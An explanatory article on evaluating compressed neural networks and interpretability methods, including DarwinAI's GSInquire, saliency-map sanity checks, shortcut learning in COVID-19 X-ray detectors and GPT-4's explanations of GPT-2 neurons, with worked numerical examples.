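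Across four models, the agent's recipes beat the strongest public ones by an average of 0.9 points with 4-bit weights and 2.2 points with 3-bit weights. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the gain was 1.4 points. To find out how much the agent contributed, Li and colleagues replaced it on one model with greedy search, a simple algorithm, and kept the methods and the score the same. With 4-bit weights alone, greedy search gained 1.2 points, compared with the agent's 1.3. With 8-bit activations as well, greedy search ended 0.9 points below the best public recipe, while the agent ended 0.1 points above it. A language model's judgement therefore seems to matter for some compression problems and hardly at all for others.

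### What equal accuracy hides

Suppose a network and its compressed version each make errors on 100 of 1,000 test cases. If they share s of those errors, there are 200 − 2s cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Both are 90% accurate whether they make all the same errors, which makes that number 0, or share none, which makes it 200.

The boat network is a small example of this. The original and the version with the background's weight set to 0 are both 50% accurate, but they disagree on two of the four pictures.

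Pruning ResNet-50 with AMC lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 points, but that figure is the difference between the errors that pruning added and those it removed. Judging from the two accuracies alone, the share of images on which pruning turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right could be anywhere from 0.02% to almost 48%. The true share, which He and colleagues don't report, is probably much closer to the low end because the pruned network started from the original's weights.

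Averages over several abilities can hide losses in the same way. Li and colleagues quantised Qwen3.5-9B to 3-bit weights, and their recipe beat the best public one by 1.6 points on average. It scored 3.2 points higher in mathematics but 4.4 points lower in following instructions. Someone who needs a model to keep to a required format would be better off with the public recipe, despite its lower average.

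Perplexity can understate the loss of factual knowledge even more. In the experiment with Gemini, the perplexity reported to the agent rose by 34% over the whole process. On FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by half, from 50.6% to 25.2%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 32.4% to 2.1%. Kodathala and Vunnam also cite LLM-KICK, an earlier benchmark in which models pruned in fixed patterns lost over 97% of their accuracy on such questions while their perplexity hardly changed.

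A more direct approach is to compare the two models' predictions, whether right or wrong. The score in *QDA* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one position in a text is:

D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

In this formula, p(v) is the probability that the original model gives to the next fragment v, q(v) is the compressed model's probability for it, and the sum covers all possible fragments. D is 0 if the two models agree exactly. If the original gives 90% to one fragment and 10% to another, and the compressed model gives them 60% and 40%, both still prefer the same fragment, but D is about 0.23. D can therefore detect a change before the preferred fragment changes. Li and colleagues average D over about a million positions. In 82% of the 44 pairs of compressed models they checked, the model with the lower divergence was also more accurate.

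An average over a million positions can still hide rare failures. One recipe for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered the divergence by 30%, but when the compressed model wrote its own long answers, 12 of 191 hit the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. Most of the 12 were programming answers that repeated the same debugging steps. The divergence didn't reflect this because the compressed model only had to predict the next fragment of texts the original had written, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. The agent noticed the cut-off answers and trained the compressed model further on its own long answers. The final version beat the best public recipe by 1.3 points.

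The benchmarks in *QDA* cover mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. They don't test whether a compressed model still refuses dangerous requests, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it does.

### Is a smaller network easier to understand?

A network with fewer weights has fewer parts to inspect, but each part may do more jobs. Under the superposition hypothesis, an ordinary network packs the computations of a much larger and tidier network into a limited number of units. If so, compressing it further could make each unit harder to interpret.

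In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new language models on Python code instead of compressing a finished network. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

They then looked for the *circuit* behind each of 20 simple tasks, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. They found it by freezing as many units as possible at their average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Performance on a task held up when they froze everything outside its circuit, but dropped severely when they froze the circuit itself.

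One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (units and the points where they read or write data) and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another outputs a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value from there to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

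Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full model did start to close long nested lists with one bracket too few. They could also make it add an extra bracket by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Knowing the mechanism led the researchers to errors they had not yet observed, which none of the compression scores above can do.

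Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Each circuit that the team studied by hand took about a day to work out, and even the one for brackets has 283 connections to the rest of the model.

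The experiments also suggest that it is better to reduce the number of connections per unit than the network's total size. When the team enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller. A compact network like AttoNet-D has few channels, but not necessarily few connections per unit.

For networks that already exist, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

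## What did the generative synthesis tools report about a network?

DarwinAI also marketed generative synthesis as a way to understand networks. During the search for smaller networks, a component called the inquisitor probes each new one. DarwinAI's researchers turned the inquisitor into GSInquire, a tool that marks the parts of an image that led to a network's decision. They also published scores for how far to trust a network's answers, and the company sold a platform that reported on individual layers.

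### How GSInquire marks an image

GSInquire outputs *critical factors*, which are meant to be the parts of an input that the network relied on for one decision. According to *TB-Net*, a paper on a network that detects tuberculosis, these are specific regions of the image, whereas a heatmap grades the whole image by relative importance.

*COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020) gives the fullest description of GSInquire, which it applies to a network that analyses chest X-rays. GSInquire adapts the usual cycle of generator and inquisitor by setting up the generator to produce the network being examined instead of a new one. The inquisitor probes that network with the X-ray image, and the cycle runs as usual until the inquisitor outputs Δθ_G, its changes to the generator's parameters. A transformation T then converts Δθ_G into a map of the critical factors with the same layout as the image.

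The explanation depends on T, which Wang and colleagues don't define. It isn't obvious why changes meant to improve the generator would identify the pixels that led to a particular decision, and without a definition of T, nobody outside the company can check whether they do.

DarwinAI had commercial reasons to leave this out. EP&T Magazine's *DarwinAI explains explainability* calls GSInquire the team's "own proprietary technique". In *Explaining AI explainability*, an interview on the Practical AI podcast, chief executive Sheldon Fernandez said the company had issued papers on its technology "without giving away the core IP" (intellectual property).

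### The impact score

Researchers can test an explanation without knowing how a tool produced it. In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) proposed removing the critical factors from the image and running the network again. If the network relied on them, its decision should change or its confidence (the probability it gives to the class it chooses) should drop.

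Suppose the network assigns an image to class y with confidence z, and assigns the image without its critical factors to class y′ with confidence z′. The *impact score* over n images is:

I = (1/n) · Σ [ y′ ≠ y or z′ ≤ τ·z ]

The bracket equals 1 if either condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set τ to 0.5, so an image counts if the network changes its decision or loses at least half of its confidence. A stricter version counts only changed decisions:

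I_strict = (1/n) · Σ [ y′ ≠ y ]

The abstract describes the impact score as a percentage of critical factors, but the formula counts images. Here is a made-up example with four pictures that a network classifies as boats:

| Picture | Before removal | After removal | Counts towards I | Counts towards I_strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boat, 90% | pier, 50% | yes | yes |
| 2 | boat, 80% | boat, 35% | yes | no |
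| 3 | boat, 90% | boat, 60% | no | no |
| 4 | boat, 70% | boat, 75% | no | no |

Picture 2 counts towards I because 35% is less than half of 80%. The impact score is therefore 2/4, or 50%, and the strict score is 1/4, or 25%. Lin and colleagues show a real photograph with a result like Picture 4's, where removing the marked region made the network more confident.

### GSInquire against three other methods

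Lin and colleagues applied the score to 410 ImageNet photographs that the network ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They compared GSInquire with three other attribution methods. LIME approximates the network with a simple linear model and interprets that model. SHAP and Expected Gradients approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among its contributors. LIME and SHAP need only the network's inputs and outputs, while Expected Gradients and GSInquire also use its internals.

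In the table below, the last two columns convert the published percentages into numbers of photographs.

| Method | I | I_strict | Decision changed | Only confidence fell by half or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.05% | 35.12% | 144 | 12 |
| SHAP | 44.15% | 40.24% | 165 | 16 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.22% | 47.80% | 196 | 14 |
| GSInquire | 76.10% | 50.73% | 208 | 104 |

GSInquire's impact score is almost 25 points higher than that of Expected Gradients, a difference of 102 photographs. In 90 of those, the network kept its decision and only lost confidence. GSInquire changed the decision in 12 more photographs than Expected Gradients, which could be due to the choice of photographs.

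A method can also raise its impact score by marking more of the image. A method that marked the whole image would score close to 100%, because the network would have nothing left to recognise, but the explanation would be worthless. Lin and colleagues don't report how large each method's regions were or compare them with random regions of the same size, so part of GSInquire's lead may come from marking larger regions.

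### Why removing part of an image is a doubtful test

Even if all the regions were the same size, the altered image would be unlike the complete photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on. Every pixel must have a value, so a program that "removes" a region has to fill it with something, such as black, grey or a blur. Lin and colleagues don't specify what they used. The network's training didn't determine how it should respond to such a hole. Its confidence may fall because the removed region contained evidence for the prediction, or because the hole itself disrupts the prediction. For instance, the edges of a rectangular hole might resemble a window or a television. The impact score counts both cases as successes for the explanation.

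The boat network doesn't have this problem. Setting its background input to 0 describes a boat out of the water, which is a possible picture. That combination never occurred in its training pictures either, which is why it exposes the shortcut. So a test can usefully go beyond the training data, provided it removes one feature without adding another. For photographs, it would be better to replace the region with something plausible, or at least to check how much the network's confidence falls when a region of the same size is removed elsewhere.

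The impact score also doesn't measure whether the network *should* rely on the factors that determine its answers. For a boat on water, an explanation that identified the water as the reason for the boat network's answer would rightly get a perfect score, even though the water is a shortcut.

### Adversarial patches and impact coverage

The first experiment used 410 photographs, all correctly classified, so it couldn't show whether GSInquire explains errors. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues caused errors by pasting an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a network choose a particular wrong class, onto the same photographs at random positions and angles. They kept only the images for which the patch worked. Since they knew that the patch had caused the errors, they also knew which region a good explanation should mark.

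*Impact coverage* measures how well the marked region matches the patch:

I_coverage = (1/n) · Σ |a ∩ c| / |a ∪ c|

For each image, a is the area of the patch and c is the area of the critical factors. The fraction divides the area that they share by the total area that they cover together, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they don't touch. (The published formula has the symbol for "or" in the numerator, but the text describes the measure as intersection-over-union, which is the version given here.)

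Across five patch sizes, GSInquire's average coverage ranged from 13.9% to 20.0%. SHAP reached at most 3.5%, Expected Gradients 2.6% and LIME 1.5%. This is stronger evidence for GSInquire than the first experiment, because marking most of the image no longer guarantees a high score. But 20% is still a poor match. The marked region could lie inside the patch and cover a fifth of it, which would be a useful clue, or it could cover the whole patch and four times as much area around it, in which case an engineer might not notice the patch.

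The impact scores for this experiment contain a mistake. With the smallest patch, GSInquire's I is 66.9% and its I_strict is 68.0%, but I_strict cannot exceed I because every changed decision counts towards both. Lin and colleagues may have swapped the columns. Either way, GSInquire scored about two thirds, SHAP and Expected Gradients roughly 35% to 44%, and LIME about 10%.

### The trust scores

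In 2020 the group turned from single decisions to whole networks. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from the idea that people should trust a network less if it gives wrong answers confidently or right answers hesitantly. If C is the network's confidence in an answer, the *question-answer trust* Q is:

Q = C^α if the answer is right

Q = (1 − C)^β if the answer is wrong

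The exponents α and β control how strongly confidence raises the score for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Wong and colleagues set both to 1. At 90% confidence, a right answer then scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. They suggest a higher β for medical uses, where a confident mistake can harm a patient. With β = 2, the wrong answer would score 0.1², or 0.01.

Averaging Q over all test images of one class gives that class's value in the *trust spectrum*. Averaging over the classes as well gives a single number, the *NetTrustScore*. Wong and colleagues calculated it for four networks on 2,500 ImageNet photographs:

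| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does, but the gaps are smaller. ResNet-50 is 6.9 points more accurate than MobileNet-V2, yet its NetTrustScore is only 0.037 higher. Wong and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in trust to ResNet-50's greater confidence in its wrong answers.

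The trust scores only approximately measure calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a network gives ten answers with 90% confidence each and gets nine right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average Q is (9 · 0.9 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.82. If it gave the same answers with 100% confidence, it would be overconfident, but its average Q would rise to 0.90. Tuning a network to maximise this score could therefore make its confidence less reliable.

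The scores also don't show how the network works internally, because the formula uses only answers and confidences. But the trust spectrum can help an engineer decide where to look. All four networks scored very low on the classes "screen" and "monitor". Both words can describe the same object, so the problem may lie in the dataset's labels rather than in the networks. ResNet-50 had the highest NetTrustScore, but its answers for "screen" fell into two groups, one with very low trust. Wong and colleagues suggest studying what the images in that group have in common. A follow-up paper, *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (2020), introduces a *trust matrix*, which groups the scores by both the right answer and the network's answer. This could show, for example, whether the low scores for "screen" come from pictures that the network labels "monitor".

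### What the commercial platform reported

DarwinAI added its first explanation features to the platform in November 2018, two months after the launch. insideHPC's *DarwinAI Announces Explainability Platform for Neural Network Performance* (2018) describes a breakdown of a model's performance on specific tasks "at the layer or neuron level", intended to help developers make their designs more efficient and accurate. The announcement doesn't explain how the tool measured a layer's contribution or include a sample report. Fernandez said the platform already used this information to shrink networks, and the company was now showing it to clients. If so, the reports probably helped engineers find parts of a network they could remove, rather than causes of its errors.

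The tools did not yet report on inputs or datasets, but DarwinAI planned to release "root-cause analysis" within months to identify the inputs that most influenced a particular decision. The name is an overstatement, because attribution can't establish root causes. The company expected the results to point engineers to misleading correlations, biases in the data and unusual cases, and to ways to correct them.

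A customer's account suggests that DarwinAI delivered some of this. Drew Gray, chief technology officer of the self-driving company Voyage, told EP&T Magazine that DarwinAI's tools turned explanations into recommendations for changing a model's design and adding to its training data. He gave no example of a recommendation or of a network that improved because of one.

### The car that turned left under a purple sky

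DarwinAI's best-known example of a diagnosis concerns a self-driving car. Intel's *DarwinAI Makes AI Applications More Efficient and Less of a 'Black Box'*, a newsroom article based on an interview with Fernandez, describes a DarwinAI customer's vehicle that tended to turn left when the sky was a particular shade of purple. Some of its training for turns had taken place in the Nevada desert while the sky was that colour. According to Intel, generative synthesis "helped the team recognize" the connection.

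Fernandez had told the story differently in BigDATAwire's *Bright Skies, Black Boxes, and AI* in August 2018. There, the customer found the cause "after months of painful debugging", and Fernandez didn't credit DarwinAI's software. He used the case to argue that a more systematic approach would have caught the problem sooner. The later article credits the tool with a discovery that, by the earlier account, the customer seems to have made without it.

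Both versions come from DarwinAI's chief executive, and Intel was a business partner of the company. Neither article names the customer or includes any data, so the story is weak evidence that the tool can find such faults. The fault is plausible, since it is a shortcut like the boat network's reliance on water. The customer could have tested for it by recolouring the sky in recorded footage and leaving everything else unchanged, but neither article mentions such a test. If the network steered left under a purple sky and straight ahead under a blue one, the colour would be a cause of the turn.

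## Do highlighted inputs reveal the cause of an error?

Engineers looking for a cause like the purple sky most often make a *saliency map*, a picture of the input whose brightest spots mark the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer. GSInquire's critical factors are a proprietary version of such a map. Most other maps come from published methods, so researchers have been able to test them more thoroughly.

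### Computing a map

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. The simplest saliency map uses the gradient of the network's output S with respect to each input x_i:

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

One forward pass and one backward pass give this gradient for every pixel. For the boat network, x1 + 2·x2 − 1, the gradient is 1 for the object and 2 for the background in every picture. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the attribution score introduced earlier for a single unit.

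Gradients can miss inputs that clearly matter. Suppose a detector looks for two marks on an X-ray and outputs min(x1 + x2, 1), where x1 and x2 are 1 if the marks are there. Either mark is enough for an output of 1. When both are there, a slight change to either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0. *Integrated Gradients* deals with this by choosing a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, and averaging the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the real input:

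IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0 for both marks, the gradients are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Each mark gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole output.

The choice of baseline can change the diagnosis. *Expected Gradients* averages over many baselines, usually real images. When the boat network wrongly answers "no" for a boat without water, the background again scores 0 against an empty picture. If the baselines are instead the training pictures, and half of them show a boat on water and half show neither, the object scores 0.5 and the background scores −1. The negative score correctly shows that the missing water lowered the output.

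*Occlusion* works without gradients. A program covers one patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the output falls, then repeats this for the next patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 needs 196 extra forward passes. The covering may itself disturb the network, which is also a weakness of the impact score used to test GSInquire. Occlusion also fails on the detector with two marks, because covering either mark leaves the output at 1, so both score 0.

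### Maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing any of it.

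Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using a trained network.

The bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients scores after several layers had lost their trained weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The formula includes the difference between the image and the baseline as a factor, so wherever the image is as black as the baseline, the score is 0 whatever the weights. The object's outline therefore stays visible even if the network no longer recognises the object.

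Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence, and a person could easily have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for those of a working network.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a useful map must pass the check, but passing doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. Researchers still use the check on new designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its model's maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised. Wang and colleagues, who used GSInquire to audit their X-ray network COVID-Net, don't report such a check.

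### COVID-Net's training data

In 2020, Wang and colleagues used generative synthesis to build COVID-Net, which sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They required it to catch at least 80% of COVID-19 cases and to be right in at least 80% of the cases it labelled as COVID-19. It reached 91.0% and 98.9% respectively, with an overall accuracy of 93.3%.

The 13,975 images came from five public repositories, and only 358 showed COVID-19. All the normal images came from one repository, the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, which supplied no COVID-19 images. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from. The test images came from the same repositories, so this shortcut would have helped the network meet both requirements.

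Wang and colleagues used GSInquire to look for signs that COVID-Net was right for the wrong reasons. In several images of COVID-19 cases, the critical factors lay mainly in the lungs. They concluded that the network was "not relying on improper information", such as symbols printed on the image. A few examples can't support such a general claim. They also described the network as "by no means a production-ready solution".

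### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied detectors trained on this kind of data. The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital before the disease existed. DeGrave and colleagues call this near "worst-case" confounding, because any consistent difference between the sources also separates the COVID-19 images from the others. The second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others.

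DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the first dataset and tested them on new images from both that dataset and the Spanish one. On the Spanish images, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, so collecting images from one region hadn't solved the problem. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infections that weren't visible in the images are unlikely to have caused the drop.

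To find out what the networks relied on, the team made maps with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative training images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm, arrows, or the letters that radiographers add to mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

The team then trained a generative adversarial network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This kind of network learns to alter images until a second network can't distinguish them from real ones. The trained network made the lungs more or less opaque, as real disease would, but also frequently added or removed letters and changed the borders. The detectors reliably put the altered images in the opposite class.

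Neither the maps nor the altered images show how much one feature matters by itself, so DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging from the published p-values, about four of these swaps affected the negative image more than the marker swap did, and none affected the positive image more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds.

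These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps because each changes one suspected feature and comes with a control. They show that the markers and the position of the shoulders influenced the output, but not how much each contributed to the overall loss of performance.

### Was COVID-Net one of them?

DeGrave and colleagues cite COVID-Net as one of the detectors whose approach they followed, but they describe testing only their own networks, mainly of a standard design called DenseNet-121. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) nevertheless calls COVID-Net one of "the faulty models". DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the team rebuilt typical detectors because researchers were publishing instructions instead of trained models. The study therefore shows how training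 data like COVID-Net's can affect a network, but it does not establish what COVID-Net itself relied on.

COVID-Net's weights were available, however, so other researchers could test it directly. In *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, Banerjee, Sinha and colleagues (2020) ran it on three collections of X-rays from before the pandemic, where any COVID-19 prediction had to be a false alarm. They also ran it on X-rays taken in early 2020 at Emory hospitals in the United States, using virus test results as the correct labels.

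| X-rays | Years taken | Share that COVID-Net labelled COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 2002–2017 | 55.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2011–2016 | 23.4% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 1992–2015 | 0.5% |
| Emory, negative or no virus test | 2020 | 61% |
| Emory, positive virus test | 2020 | 61% |

At Emory, COVID-Net labelled infected and uninfected patients as COVID-19 cases equally often, so its labels gave almost no information about who was infected. Some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, which would explain missed cases but not the false alarms.

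ChestX-ray14 is the exception in the table. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that it contains more cases with nodules and masses and fewer that resemble COVID-19. But the RSNA challenge, which supplied all of COVID-Net's normal training images, took its X-rays from the same hospital collection as ChestX-ray14, so COVID-Net may simply have learned to classify images from this source as negative for COVID-19. The figures fit that explanation well but don't prove it.

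Banerjee and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps of some errors and concluded from them that COVID-Net focused mainly on support devices, such as breathing tubes, which are common in intensive care. Their own results give this little support. According to a table caption, COVID-Net flagged 52.7% of the CheXpert images with support devices, slightly less than the 55.3% it flagged in the whole collection. For MIMIC-CXR, the rates were 21.2% and 23.4%. Devices may have mattered in the images the team looked at, but they can't explain why there were so many false alarms overall.

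### A shortcut with no location

*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) tested a later version of COVID-Net along with four standard networks. On test images from a later edition of COVIDx, COVID-Net's own dataset, 99% of COVID-Net's positive answers were correct and it caught 77% of the cases. On images from Valencia, these figures fell to 55% and 41%. Half of the test images were positive, so random positive answers would have been correct 50% of the time. The Valencia images are also harder, since even networks trained on them caught only 59% to 71% of cases.

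For the four standard networks, saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including places where X-rays carry text. The obvious fix is to black out everything except the lungs, which Dhont and colleagues did in every image before retraining the networks. The table shows the share of COVID-19 cases that each network detected after training on COVIDx.

| Network | COVIDx, whole image | COVIDx, lungs only | Valencia, whole image | Valencia, lungs only |
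|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 85% | 80% | 44% | 43% |
| ResNet50 | 77% | 87% | 48% | 64% |
| InceptionV3 | 84% | 80% | 55% | 51% |
| DenseNet201 | 87% | 86% | 55% | 71% |

With the masking, ResNet50 and DenseNet201 caught clearly more cases in Valencia, so Dhont and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it made no difference. But all four models remained far less reliable in Valencia, where at most 63% of each model's positive answers were correct, than on COVIDx, where at least 95% were.

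The networks had evidently found another shortcut inside the lungs. Dhont and colleagues attribute it to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise, that remained after they tried to standardise the images. The first maps could still have been right, since the original networks may well have used the text and the retrained ones had to use something else. But removing the highlighted regions did not remove the fault, because it came from the way the data had been put together.

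A further test supports this. Dhont and colleagues trained the standard networks on COVID-19 images from COVIDx and negative images from Valencia, then tested them on COVID-19 images from Valencia and negative images from COVIDx. The networks caught only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19 cases, far fewer than guessing would have caught. They had learned to treat an image from Valencia as negative.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for such differences without examining a COVID-19 detector. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, changed the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to recognise the altered half. Training used no COVID-19 labels, so these "detectives" could only use contrast or sharpness. The researchers then used them to score images from existing COVID-19 datasets and measured the AUC,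 the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

On COVIDx, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three datasets assembled by medical institutions, both were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 detector trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A detector trained on data from a single American health system, with positive and negative images from the same hospitals and months, had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

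The detectives show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a given network uses it. They do show why COVID-Net's maps gave poor grounds for reassurance. Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a network that relied on them could produce a map with bright lungs, just as a network that had learned to recognise the disease could.

### Known and unknown faults

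Medical researchers can't be sure they have found every shortcut in a real dataset, so Adebayo continued the 2018 work with deliberately planted faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used four: a misleading feature in the training images, wrong training labels, layers with random weights, and test images unlike the training data.

Some of these faults are easier to find with a map than others. A misleading feature usually has a location, so a map could highlight it. Wrong labels are harder to detect, because if a network has learned to call boats piers, a map of its answer could correctly highlight the boat and look normal. Some methods can't reveal random weights at all. The 2018 check had already shown that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map whether the weights are trained or random.

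The 2020 tests also made the task easier than it is in practice, because the misleading feature was known in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up that Adebayo also worked on, argues that discovering which feature is misleading is harder. According to the paper, maps and other explanations have often exposed features that people already suspected, but seem to work poorly for unexpected ones. It adds that users have had difficulty diagnosing errors with these explanations.

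The X-ray studies fit this pattern. Radiologists know that a printed letter is no sign of disease, so a letter highlighted on a map stands out. Nobody would notice anything odd about highlighted lungs, even if the network was relying on the scanner's contrast.

Maps are still useful to someone who already has a suspicion or the means to test one. DeGrave and colleagues saw bright side markers on their maps, swapped the markers and confirmed that they mattered. Banerjee and colleagues saw bright breathing tubes, but their counts didn't support the idea that the tubes mattered. Both maps gave the researchers something worth checking with little effort. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems only become clear over many, which is a fair criticism of the audit of COVID-Net.

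### Two networks with the same maps

Even a map that passes every check shows only which parts of the input the answer is sensitive to, not how the network computes the answer from them. For example, the boat network computes x1 + 2·x2 − 1. A second network that computes x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 has the same gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion scores on every picture, because the constant affects none of them.

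Yet the two networks make different errors. Both fail to detect a boat without water, but only the first falsely detects a boat in images of water alone. An engineer with just the maps could see that both networks rely heavily on the background, but not which one makes the false detection.

In a large network, many computations can connect the same pixels to the same answer. One detector might combine the brightness of the lungs with their texture to recognise fluid, and another might use the same pixels to identify the scanner. Someone has to examine the units inside the network to tell these computations apart.

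## Can a language model say what a network's neurons do?

Researchers who study language models usually call a unit a *neuron*. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to examine one by one.

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and scored the explanations automatically (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*).

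### How the scoring works

For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a few passages on which the neuron was most active, with the activation for each fragment of text rescaled to run from 0 to 10. It writes an explanation, such as "words for boats".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some new passages. It predicts how active the neuron was on each fragment.
3. A program compares these predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between them.

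If p_i is the predicted activation for fragment i, a_i is the real one, and p̄ and ā are their averages, the correlation is:

r = Σ (p_i − p̄)(a_i − ā) / √( Σ (p_i − p̄)² · Σ (a_i − ā)² )

Here is a made-up case with four words:

| Word | Predicted from "words for boats" | Real activation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| lake | 0 | 1 |
| ferry | 8 | 9 |
| boat | 10 | 10 |

The averages are 4.5 and 5, so r = 82 / √(83 · 82), or about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect score. The correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 5 would score the same.

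Strong activations dominate this score. Suppose the same neuron also responds weakly to legal terms. On eight words, its activations are 10 and 9 for two boats, 2 for each of three legal terms, and 0 for the other three. The explanation "words for boats" leads to predictions of 10 for both boats and 0 for everything else. It scores about 0.97, even though it misses three of the five words that activated the neuron. In a contract that never mentions a boat, the same explanation would lead to predictions of 0 throughout and account for none of the neuron's activity.

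Bills and colleagues partly guarded against this by scoring each explanation on random passages as well as on those with the strongest activations. Even so, only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that scored above 0.7, the score at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variance in the activations. When they used only random passages, the number fell to 732. Explanations written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing wasn't the only problem.

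"Language models can explain neurons in language models" warns that a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and may fail on unfamiliar text. To determine whether a neuron responds to boats or to water, GPT-4 would have needed a passage that mentioned only one of them, but it had no way to obtain such a passage.

### An agent that chooses its own experiments

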